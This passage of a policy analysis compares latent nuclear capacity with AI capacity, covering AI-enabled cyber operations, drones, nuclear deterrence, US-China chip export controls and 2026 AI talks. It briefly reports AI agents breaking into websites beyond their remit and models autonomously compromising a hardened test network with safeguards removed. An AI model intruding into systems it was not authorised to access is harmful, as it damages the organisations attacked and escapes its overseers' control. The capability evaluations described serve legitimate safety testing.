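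| Syria, 2007 | Secret, unfinished reactor | No | Enemy of Israel | Israeli attack |
| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Uranium for about ten bombs | Yes, until June 2025 | Enemy of Israel and the United States | Two wars |

The amount of capacity does not explain which states were attacked. Japan had the most and was not attacked, while Iraq and Syria were attacked when they were still years from a bomb. Inspections do not explain it either, since Iraq and Iran both admitted inspectors and were still attacked, though doubts about what else they were hiding made those inspections less reassuring than Japan's.

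Hostility as an explanation fits all five cases. An American alliance helps, partly because an ally with a nuclear protector has less need of its own bomb. The alliance also gives Washington an easier way to stop a programme than bombing it, as Sneider's threat to South Korea showed. But a nuclear guarantee is not essential. Brazil has none, yet its nine sensitive fuel plants have never been attacked, most likely because it has no enemy with both the reason and the means to do so.

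A hostile state may decide not to attack if the target can retaliate. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, but it negotiated instead, because North Korean artillery could have killed many people in Seoul. Iraq and Syria had no comparable way to retaliate against Israel, and Iran had lost much of its ability to do so by 2025.

Some of these conflicts might have happened without any nuclear programme, because hostile states are also the ones most likely to want a bomb. Israel had other reasons to fight Iran, including Iran's missiles and the militias it armed. The raids on Iraq and Syria are better evidence that capacity itself mattered, because each time Israel bombed a single reactor and then stopped. Even in those cases, Israel was reacting to an enemy's capacity when it could destroy that capacity with little effort or risk.

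Latency has led to fewer arms races than its critics feared. Argentina and Brazil, long-standing rivals, both learned to enrich uranium, but neither built a bomb, and in 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's plants. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that his country would follow as soon as possible if Iran developed a nuclear bomb. Iran had already been enriching uranium for more than a decade, but he tied the threat to a bomb. Saudi Arabia has also sought the right to enrich uranium itself, however. If it succeeds, it will be able to respond faster to an Iranian bomb, and Iran will have less warning of a Saudi one.

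## AI capacity as latent military potential

AI capacity consists of chips and data centres, trained models, skilled people, and perhaps industry that AI might expand. Most of it belongs to companies that use it to serve paying customers. Nuclear inspectors can weigh enriched uranium and know roughly how much a bomb needs, but nobody has a comparable measure for AI.

The same chips can train AI models and run them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that national power may come to depend on chips as it once did on wealth and population, because enough capable AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) could rival a skilled workforce. A data centre that handles customer service in the morning could search for flaws in a rival's software in the afternoon, without any change to the building.

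A trained model is a large file of numbers. Copying it is quick and cheap, so a state can use the same model in a thousand offices at once, and a rival that steals the file gets the whole model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that China could steal American models. A thief would still need chips to run the models and people who knew how to use them. Retraining people for military work takes longer than adapting software, since an engineer who builds shopping assistants probably knows little about air-defence radar and may refuse to learn.

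The industrial expansion that AI might bring is still a forecast. Aschenbrenner expects robots to automate physical labour and thinks economic growth could reach tens of per cent a year. Until something like that happens, weapons will come from ordinary factories, and he thinks China is better at building things than the United States. He says that in about a decade China added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total.

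### Cyber operations

Conversion to military use is probably fastest in cyber operations, because a commercial model may already have the military capability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this by letting models attack simulated company networks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, from the American company Anthropic, became the first to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended one. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. On 1 December AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two models had done so.

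Zero Energy had stronger security than the earlier network and no deliberately planted way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no login. Their only instruction was to obtain the scrambled password of the research division's chief administrator. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the time and cost of the typical successful run.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
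|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | All | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A thousand such attempts at $168 each would cost $168,000, less than many companies pay one senior security expert. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of experts is the main reason cyber operations have not had strategic effects, and that AI will relieve the shortage.

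The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The network had automated protection but no security staff watching for intruders, and AISI had switched off one important Windows defence for technical reasons. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports that he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

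AISI tested the models without the safeguards that make public versions refuse to help with attacks. Those safeguards restrict customers, but not the company or a government working with it. In September 2026, OpenAI had already classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. A government with full access to such a model could start using it against a rival within days.

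Disabling a rival's armed forces would take much longer than breaking into one network. The attacker has to find the right systems, get in, stay hidden and strike them all at once, and some of those systems are not connected to the internet. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, notes that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every reason to use all its cyber capabilities. AISI's result shows that breaking in has become much cheaper, but the other steps in such a campaign remain untested.

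Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) examined nine arguments that cyber conflict favours offence and nine that it favours defence, and concluded that AI would not favour one side in every case. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* expects attackers to benefit first and defenders later, much as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws. It notes that when AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face in 2026, the company's own AI agents helped it detect them almost instantly.

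The defender's advantage depends on repairing flaws as well as finding them. If state B's model finds a flaw in hours and state A's power companies take months to install the repair, B is ahead even if A has the same model. Haigh advises organisations to fix weaknesses within hours rather than days, which few can do now.

### Drones and other mass-produced weapons

A state can quickly convert a drone's software to military use, but it has to build the hardware. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe recall how quickly commercial drones became weapons in the Nagorno-Karabakh war of 2020. They expect that with AI such conversions could take hours rather than months, because a model can learn a new task without new hardware. This is plausible when existing drones are used for reconnaissance,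 but a crop-spraying drone also needs explosives to attack tanks, and it has to be replaced after it hits one.

Numbers matter greatly in this kind of fighting. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) advise the American military to look for ways of using AI that exploit mass. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won* describes an example from their report in which 950 cheap drones beat a smaller force of better ones. The reasoning comes from a mathematical model from around the time of the First World War. The best-known model of that period is Lanchester's square law, which defines a force's strength as the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units.

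Suppose 300 cheap drones fight 100 drones that are each four times as effective. If a force's strength is the effectiveness of each drone times the square of the number of drones, the cheap drones have a strength of 300², or 90,000, and the better drones have 4 × 100², or 40,000. The larger force destroys the smaller one and has about 224 drones left. The better drones would each have to be nine times as effective to fight to a draw. The model assumes that every drone can find and fire at any enemy drone, which jamming and bad weather would prevent, but it explains why a state with many factories might beat one with better software.

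Weisiger argues that no system survives long on a battlefield with so much firepower, so an army that relies on AI weapons must keep replacing them, and the rate of supply limits what they can achieve. If an army used up 10,000 drones a month, 20,000 requisitioned civilian drones would last two months, after which its factories would have to supply more. The United States took about twenty-seven months to deliver 50,000 military aircraft after Roosevelt's speech. Drones are far simpler than bombers, so new plants should open sooner, but the drones still need motors, batteries, explosives and trained crews.

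James Fearon, whose work on commitment problems underlies the bargaining model, writes in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that AI's most important military effect may be to make one country's defence industry far more efficient than any other's. He adds that this would require solving political and organisational problems that probably depend more on the country than on its AI.

### Research on new weapons

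A state might also use AI to invent weapons that nobody has today. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang see superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, as a way to speed up all future military innovation. Aschenbrenner thinks it could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He illustrates this with the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of twenty to thirty years lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

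These forecasts depend heavily on which parts of weapons development AI would speed up. Suppose a new weapon normally takes ten years: three for research and design, two for testing, and five to build factories and train crews. If AI did only the research and design ten times as fast, the weapon would still take 7.3 years, and a rival that got the same AI a year later would finish a year later. If AI made every stage ten times as fast, the weapon would take one year, and the leader would have it just as the rival began. Aschenbrenner's forecast requires something close to the second case, which is why it relies so heavily on robot factories.

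In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that using AI to automate engineering and office work, even without robots, could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. He cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales.

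Even if AI made all of that free, the companies would still have 31 to 51 per cent of their current costs, because that share goes on production. Pimpale argues that production costs would fall too, because they include engineers' time and the prices of parts, which reflect research and testing. A satellite's star tracker, for example, can cost over $100,000 although its physical components may cost only a few thousand. Total costs could therefore fall tenfold if suppliers also automate and buyers still trust parts that have had less testing, but the companies' accounts do not show that this is likely.

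| Use | What exists now | What conversion still requires | Rough conversion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Models that can break into a hardened test network | Targets, ways in, and avoiding detection | Days for a first attack, probably months for a large campaign |
| Drones | Civilian drones and adaptable software | Explosives, parts, factories and crews | Weeks for existing drones, a year or more for a large new supply |
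| New weapons | AI that helps researchers | Discoveries, tests, factories and training | Unknown, probably years |

AISI has measured only the break-in. The times in the last column are estimates, and the one for new weapons is little more than a guess.

### The arms-control "dead zone"

Military and civilian uses of AI look alike, and the technology is deeply embedded in both sectors. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control. To check that a state was not using a model for war, inspectors would need to see the model's algorithms and training data and how the state used it, which would also reveal many unrelated secrets.

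AI may also make other weapons harder to recognise. Warships have living quarters for their crews, and drones once had obviously military designs. But Vaynman and Volpe imagine an uncrewed cargo ship, navigated by AI and carrying missile launchers, that would look like any other cargo ship from outside. They do not think this trend is inevitable, because governments could require military systems to use distinctive hardware or safety protocols.

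Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, agree that general limits on AI would probably fail. But they argue that a project to build superintelligence, the most dangerous kind of AI project, would be the easiest to inspect. It would be distinguishable from most civilian AI because it would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see. It would also not yet be part of the economy. A state could reduce what inspectors might learn by keeping the computers that train such a system away from those that run military software.

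Satellites can show how large a data centre is, but not what its chips are computing. Katzke and Futerman's argument works best if a government builds superintelligence in a separate programme, like the one that produced the atomic bomb, and less well if a company trains ever more capable models in the same buildings that serve its customers. In the second case, a rival could see the capacity without knowing how close the company was to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that their argument would weaken if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

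The two positions address different fears. If A fears that B will use an existing model for cyberattacks, Vaynman and Volpe are probably right that A could not verify B's restraint and that B could begin an attack before A noticed. A would then have to treat the model itself as the warning. If A fears a future superintelligence, it can at least watch the construction of large data centres and may have years of notice.

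### Could a lead in AI become decisive?

Some writers think the leading state in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Aschenbrenner believes a lead of a year or two in superintelligence would be enough, and that even a few months might be. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat rivals in most conflicts but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons, while a state with a "strategic monopoly" would not have to fear even those.

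The second level would require the leader to overcome its rival's secure second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed with Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast how AI might do this. An attacker could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the rival's leaders off from the weapons, or shoot down whatever the rival launched.

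#### Submarines and mobile missiles

Missile submarines are probably the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, only low-frequency sound travels far, and the submarines make very little noise. According to Winter-Levy, nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with one another. Aschenbrenner thinks better sensors and analysis could find even the quietest submarines. As Pimpale describes it, radar satellites could look for the wakes that submarines sometimes leave on the surface, laser satellites could search the upper 200 metres of water in clear weather, and underwater drones could follow each submarine once it was found.

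An attacker would have to find every submarine at once. If it had an independent 95 per cent chance of finding each of ten submarines, it would have only a 60 per cent chance of finding them all. At 99 per cent each, it would still fail about one time in ten. Winter-Levy says one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single survivor could be enough to make the attack a disaster. In practice, the chances might not be independent, since a new sensor that worked against one submarine might work against all of them, although a single countermeasure could also hide them all.

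Navies can already counter submarine hunting by playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers or by jamming sensors. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, beyond the reach of enemy submarine hunters.

Truck-mounted missile launchers look more vulnerable to AI. Winter-Levy notes that the United States probably already collects more images and signals than its analysts can examine, and that Beijing has paraded many of its launchers, so a model could learn what they look like. This could greatly reduce the area an attacker must search. The defender can hide its launchers in tunnels, cover roads with netting, build dummies or drive faster. It can also move them at night or under cloud, although that would not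 help against the radar satellites Pimpale describes, which work in the dark and in any weather.

#### Command networks and missile defence

A cyberattack might prevent a rival's leaders from ordering retaliation, even if their weapons survived. Fearon accepts that AI could open new ways to do this, but he thinks states can respond by disconnecting more of their nuclear systems from other networks and using printed codes for the remaining communications. Any outage would also probably be temporary, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons before the network recovered. The AISI results make it reasonable to worry about cyberattacks on command systems, but the test network was an ordinary corporate one and neither model faced human defenders.

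Missile defence depends partly on relative costs. In Pimpale's example, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, so building more missiles is much cheaper than stopping them. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender would have a tenfold cost advantage. But if each missile released nine cheap decoys that the defender could not tell from the warhead, the defender would have to fire ten interceptors, costing $1 million, and would lose that advantage.

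Fearon adds that missile defence would not stop bombs that arrive in other ways. Smugglers bring large volumes of drugs across well-guarded borders, and he thinks a frightened nuclear power might likewise hide small bombs inside its rival's territory. Russia's concerns about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. Such responses might preserve deterrence, but smuggled bombs and weapons that cruise on their own would also make accidents and false alarms more dangerous.

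#### Time to respond

Fearon considers it unlikely that AI could give a leader high confidence in a disarming attack on a state with well-prepared nuclear forces, because thousands of uncertain steps would have to succeed together and nobody can test the whole operation in advance. Winter-Levy and Lalwani likewise ask whether a president would launch hundreds of nuclear weapons because an AI system reported that it had found every Chinese one. Aschenbrenner's list of possible inventions does not address this doubt, and he says little about how the other side would respond.

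Pimpale replies that countermeasures cost money too. If AI makes satellites and interceptors ten times cheaper for B but not for A, A may be unable to build new silos and submarines as quickly as B can overcome them. This is a better argument than a list of imagined weapons, but it only holds if B keeps a large lead in AI for years. Many useful countermeasures are also cheap, and A can put up netting and decoys without AI.

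Winter-Levy thinks the critical question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. Other states would have some warning of large systems, because they would see thousands of satellites and interceptors going up, but almost no warning that a rival had become better at analyzing images it already collects. They might not find out until long after their launchers had become easy to find, so nuclear powers have reason to add decoys and move launchers more often before they have proof that the launchers can be found.

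Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, in *Engines of Power* (2023), use the history of electricity in warfare to argue that general-purpose technologies have wide but delayed military effects. They also find that these technologies favour countries with a strong civilian industry. If AI follows the same course, the leading country would gain gradually, and rivals would have time to adopt the technology. Katzke and Futerman cite this work to make the same point, but argue that superintelligence could be an exception if it produced a sudden leap in capability. The comparison is a weak guide to that case because electricity could not help to design its own successor.

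Theft or imitation could also erase a decisive lead. Aschenbrenner himself thought in 2024 that American laboratories were so poorly protected that China could steal their most important methods, or even the finished models. Vaynman and Volpe expect the major powers to reach AI milestones at nearly the same time. If either view is right, the leader would have months rather than years to design new weapons, build them and act.

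#### Advantages below the nuclear level

Fearon's argument applies mainly to a nuclear state's survival. In his view, the most serious conflicts between great powers used to be like wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins. Nuclear weapons have made them more like auctions, he argues, because they favour the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make invading it extremely dangerous. Russia's economy is about a fifteenth the size of America's, by Winter-Levy's estimate, but the United States still has limited power to coerce it.

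An AI lead could matter more in a fight over something neither side would risk nuclear war to keep, or against a country without nuclear weapons. Fearon thinks one side's conventional forces would gain a large advantage, at least for a time, if it could remove every hostile intruder from its own networks while disabling the other side's communications and targeting. In the first days of an attack on Taiwan, for instance, better targeting might help China destroy American aircraft and ships in the region.

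He guesses that once more than one state has such AI, it will favour the defence on land, because attackers have to leave cover to advance and better sensors will find them. Taiwan's defenders could gain even more, since an invading fleet has to cross about a hundred miles of open water. But they would need missiles, drones and secure communications in place when the attack began, because a short war would leave little time to convert other capacity to military use.

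## How the United States and China have responded to each other's AI capacity

The United States has responded to Chinese AI mainly by limiting the chips China can buy, and China has responded mainly by trying to do without American chips. Both governments also buy military AI, on a much smaller scale. American officials have at different times explained the chip restrictions as a reaction to existing Chinese weapons, to weapons China might build later, and to Chinese companies that compete with American ones.

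### American controls on chips

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them and the machines that make them. It gave mostly military reasons, saying that China used such chips to develop advanced weapons and speed up military decisions, though it also mentioned human rights abuses. But the restrictions covered every buyer in China. Until then the department had concentrated on blocking sales to the Chinese military and its suppliers. American officials thought that approach no longer worked, because under a policy called military-civil fusion the Chinese government encouraged companies to share technology with the military.

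Three weeks before the controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Previously, the United States had tried to stay a couple of generations ahead. His aim concerned capacity, since a larger lead would be useful whatever weapons China had at the time.

The department has changed the controls many times since. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) was the first big revision.

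| Date | American decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | Extends the limits to weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for China |
| December 2024 | Adds high-speed memory and more chipmaking equipment |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for Nvidia's H20, a still weaker chip |
| July 2025 | Lets Nvidia resume H20 sales |
| January 2026 | Starts to consider sales of the much stronger H200 case by case |
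| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in other countries |

US decisions on chip exports to China in 2025 and 2026 are hard to explain as a response to Chinese military power. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that its H20 chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nine months later it was ready to license the H200, which is nearly seven times as powerful by the measure used in the export rules. China's armed forces were no less worrying by then, but China had shown that it could cut off supplies of rare earths, metals that American industry needs, and the two governments had agreed a trade truce. President Trump also wanted the US government to receive a quarter of the revenue from H200 sales.

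The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, shared Sullivan's goal of preserving an American lead but, unlike Sullivan, favored selling chips to China. He said in July 2025 that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. On this view, selling chips adds to China's capacity now but takes customers away from the Chinese companies that might one day replace Nvidia.

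The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for H200 sales to China with a review of each licence application. According to the text in the Federal Register, buyers must screen out unauthorised remote users, and sales must not take manufacturing capacity away from American customers. A seller's exports of a chip to China may total no more than half of what it ships to customers for use in the United States. If Americans received a million H200s, China could receive 500,000. The cap therefore protects an American lead in that type of chip, but it rises with American purchases and so puts no fixed ceiling on China's capacity.

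By late 2026 US policy on China's access to AI chips was inconsistent. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three unnamed people, that the head of the bureau had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Yet on 16 November the department announced new limits on Chinese companies' access to chips in other countries. Since 2022 many of these companies had rented computing power from data centres in south-east Asia. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

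Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of processing power. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", added up across linked data centres. That equals about 760 H200s, while the largest AI data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips. Most exports of such chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also need a licence, because the department thinks chips sent there are especially likely to be diverted to China.

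The November rule is the clearest sign that Washington is worried about capacity. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia owns no hardware that the Chinese army could seize, but it can train a model there and take it home. According to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026), the rule is meant to limit China's ability to train its best models on American chips. Politics affected the timing, since the announcement followed allegations that a company in Singapore had diverted Nvidia chips to China.

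### Chinese self-reliance and retaliation

China was trying to make its own chips long before the American controls of 2022. The government set up a national chip fund in 2014 and a second one in 2019. A third, set up in May 2024, had 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two combined. The American controls probably made this effort larger and more urgent. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that China should rely on itself in AI, and that October the party's Central Committee called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies.

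China has even passed up chips that the United States was willing to sell. In 2025 its regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 and similar chips. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China had ordered few H200s because it was building its own "chip stack", which he thought was probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Beijing seems to have accepted less computing power in the short run so that a future American cutoff would do less harm, since a government that cared only about commercial success would presumably have let its companies buy the best chips available. The loss of computing power was smaller than it looks, however, because Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad.

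China's export controls have often followed American ones within days. On 2 December 2024 the United States tightened its rules on chipmaking equipment, and on 3 December China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and military electronics. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its trade blacklists to companies at least half owned by firms already listed. Ten days later China announced broad controls on rare earths, under which officials would review case by case exports for making advanced chips and for AI research with possible military uses.

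China then suspended its new rare-earth controls for a year, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended its ownership rule until 9 November 2026. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Trump and Xi extended the wider trade truce to 10 January 2027.

Chinese officials describe the American controls as an attack on their country's development. A foreign ministry spokesperson called the November rule "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security to hold back Chinese high-tech industry, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. Beijing would have reason to present the dispute as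 commercial even if it were mainly worried about military power, because other countries also want to trade freely in chips. But the complaint is partly accurate, because the controls deliberately slow civilian companies.

### Military programmes and budgets

Replicator, the best-known American programme for cheap autonomous weapons, was a response to China's existing forces. The Pentagon announced it in August 2023 and planned to field thousands of drones and uncrewed boats within two years. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defence, said it would help overcome China's greatest advantage, its mass of ships, missiles and people. She did not give Chinese progress in AI as the reason. The United States hoped to use its strength in software to offset weapons that China had already built.

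The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in the 2026 fiscal year, a little over 1 per cent of its total request. Most of that was for aircraft and other vehicles, and far less was for AI software. In July 2025 the Pentagon also awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Patell and Guest cite these awards to show that the government can obtain important AI capabilities from companies that remain independent of it.

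China publishes no figure for its spending on military AI. In 2021, researchers at Georgetown University estimated from Chinese military purchasing records that the armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on it, just under 1 per cent of the official defence budget. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon" and that the United States was seeking absolute military superiority through new technology. It also admitted that China's army lagged far behind the world's leading ones. These statements predate the recent advances in language models and concern how the American military uses technology. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its opponents do.

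### What Chinese military researchers saw in AlphaGo

The most direct evidence that civilian AI can alarm a rival is the reaction of Chinese military researchers to AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind to play the board game Go. AlphaGo beat two of the world's best players, Lee Sedol of South Korea in 2016 and Ke Jie of China in 2017. Xiao (2025), whom Patell and Guest quote, found that the researchers consistently linked DeepMind's abilities to the power of the American state, treating what a private company could do "as an extension of state capabilities".

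DeepMind was based in London and owned by Google's American parent company, and AlphaGo had no military use, so the researchers were reacting to what the program suggested about American capacity. They may also have overestimated how easily Washington could use that capacity. In 2018, after its employees protested, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone video. Patell and Guest point out that a rival's mistaken belief in close ties between companies and the government could be as dangerous as real ties. The Pentagon's later contracts with Google and other companies have made that belief more reasonable than it was in 2017.

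The researchers' influence on Chinese policy is harder to judge. Two months after Ke Jie's defeat, China's State Council issued a national plan that called AI a new focus of international competition and aimed for world leadership by 2030. But officials must have started work on such a broad plan before the match, and its numerical targets were for the size of the AI industry. Military researchers who want funding also have a reason to stress what a foreign rival can do.

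American officials have made similar connections about Chinese AI. Bessent said in November 2026 that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that were being used in cyberattacks. He was expressing a fear of conversion, since he was describing models already in use as weapons. A lead may protect the United States less than he suggested, though, because rivals can also convert American models. In November 2025 Anthropic, an American company, reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about thirty organisations.

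### The dispute over the term "arms race"

The exchange of export controls looks very much like a security dilemma because, as in Jervis's spiral model, each government's precautions alarm the other. The United States restricts chip exports to protect its lead, and regards this as defensive. China sees that Washington can cut off an essential supply, so it invests in its own chips and restricts its mineral exports. American officials then face a China that is less dependent on them and more willing to retaliate.

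A security dilemma can exist without an arms race. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, argued in 2021 that military AI did not meet the usual definition of an arms race because it made up only about 1 per cent of the US defence budget. But he thought the competition was dangerous, partly because governments that believed they were in a race might deploy systems without enough testing.

Private investment in AI is much larger than military spending on it. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in American AI companies at $109 billion in 2024, about eight times the Pentagon's 2026 request for autonomous systems, and investment in Chinese ones at $9.3 billion. These totals leave out what large technology companies spend on their own data centres, and the Chinese total also leaves out much state funding. Most of the American investment was probably not part of an arms race,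 because American companies are competing with one another for customers and would have spent the money even if China had no AI industry.

However, a small military budget is poor evidence that rivals have little to fear from AI. The four Pentagon contracts are worth at most $800 million in total, but they give the military access to models that cost the companies billions to develop. If a government can convert civilian AI to military use by paying for access and writing some new software, its defence budget will reflect only a fraction of the force it could use. Scharre's figure is evidence against the claim that the two countries are racing to field AI weapons, but it does not show whether they fear each other's unused capacity.

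Others use "race" to mean a contest to build superintelligence first. This idea has official support in the United States. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI, and the Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China, at least in public, does not yet talk or obviously behave as though it were trying to get there first. They also see less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. They think repeated American decisions to relax chip controls suggest that Washington has not consistently raced either.

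Rendall and his co-authors quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the claim that China is racing for superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if governments believe that regulation helps China. Rendall and his co-authors still think the claim could become true, because China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe that the United States is racing.

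China's public behaviour is only moderately good evidence of its aims, because a government that wanted to race but had too few chips might talk about practical applications and international cooperation until it had more. Some Chinese companies openly state larger ambitions. Alibaba's chief executive, for example, said in September 2025 that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. American policy has also changed since Rendall and colleagues published in October 2026, as the November rule closed off much of the foreign computing power that earlier rules had left available. But the H200 sales continue, and a government that believed superintelligence was both near and decisive would be unlikely to allow chip sales to its rival in return for a share of the revenue.

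The two countries' models are close in quality, which makes it harder to say who would be racing to catch up. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) cites a Stanford finding that in March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in the Arena ratings, which are based on which answers users prefer. It adds that the Chinese company DeepSeek charged $3.96 for an amount of generated text that cost $20 from Anthropic's flagship model. Users' preferences are weak evidence of military value, but they matter commercially, and a cheap Chinese model could worry American companies even if it had no military use. In October 2026 the US government told civilian agencies to stop using DeepSeek, citing data security and supply-chain risks.

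On the available evidence, the two governments are in a security dilemma over chips, but not yet in an arms race over military AI. Clear sequences of action and reaction are more common in the chip dispute than in the military programmes, and Replicator was a reaction to China's ships and missiles rather than its AI.

### The talks of 2026

While they competed over chips, the two governments also began to discuss AI accidents. At the Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. The dialogue was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said both leaders had agreed to the name, but the Chinese foreign ministry calls them the China-US AI Dialogue.

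The incident channel addresses a real danger, that one country could mistake an intrusion by the other's AI agents for an attack. OpenAI had admitted that its agents had broken into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that a similar intrusion was not deliberate. For the channel to help, officials would have to agree on what counts as an incident and who answers the call. Its scope and operation were still unclear when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

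Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of officials by the end of November. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that AI should not launch any major military operation without a human being involved. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese account mentioned only keeping AI under human control and did not refer to military systems.

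The understanding would be broader than the one Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the American government has not explained how much human involvement is enough. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. If one approval were enough, either army could still automate nearly everything that follows.

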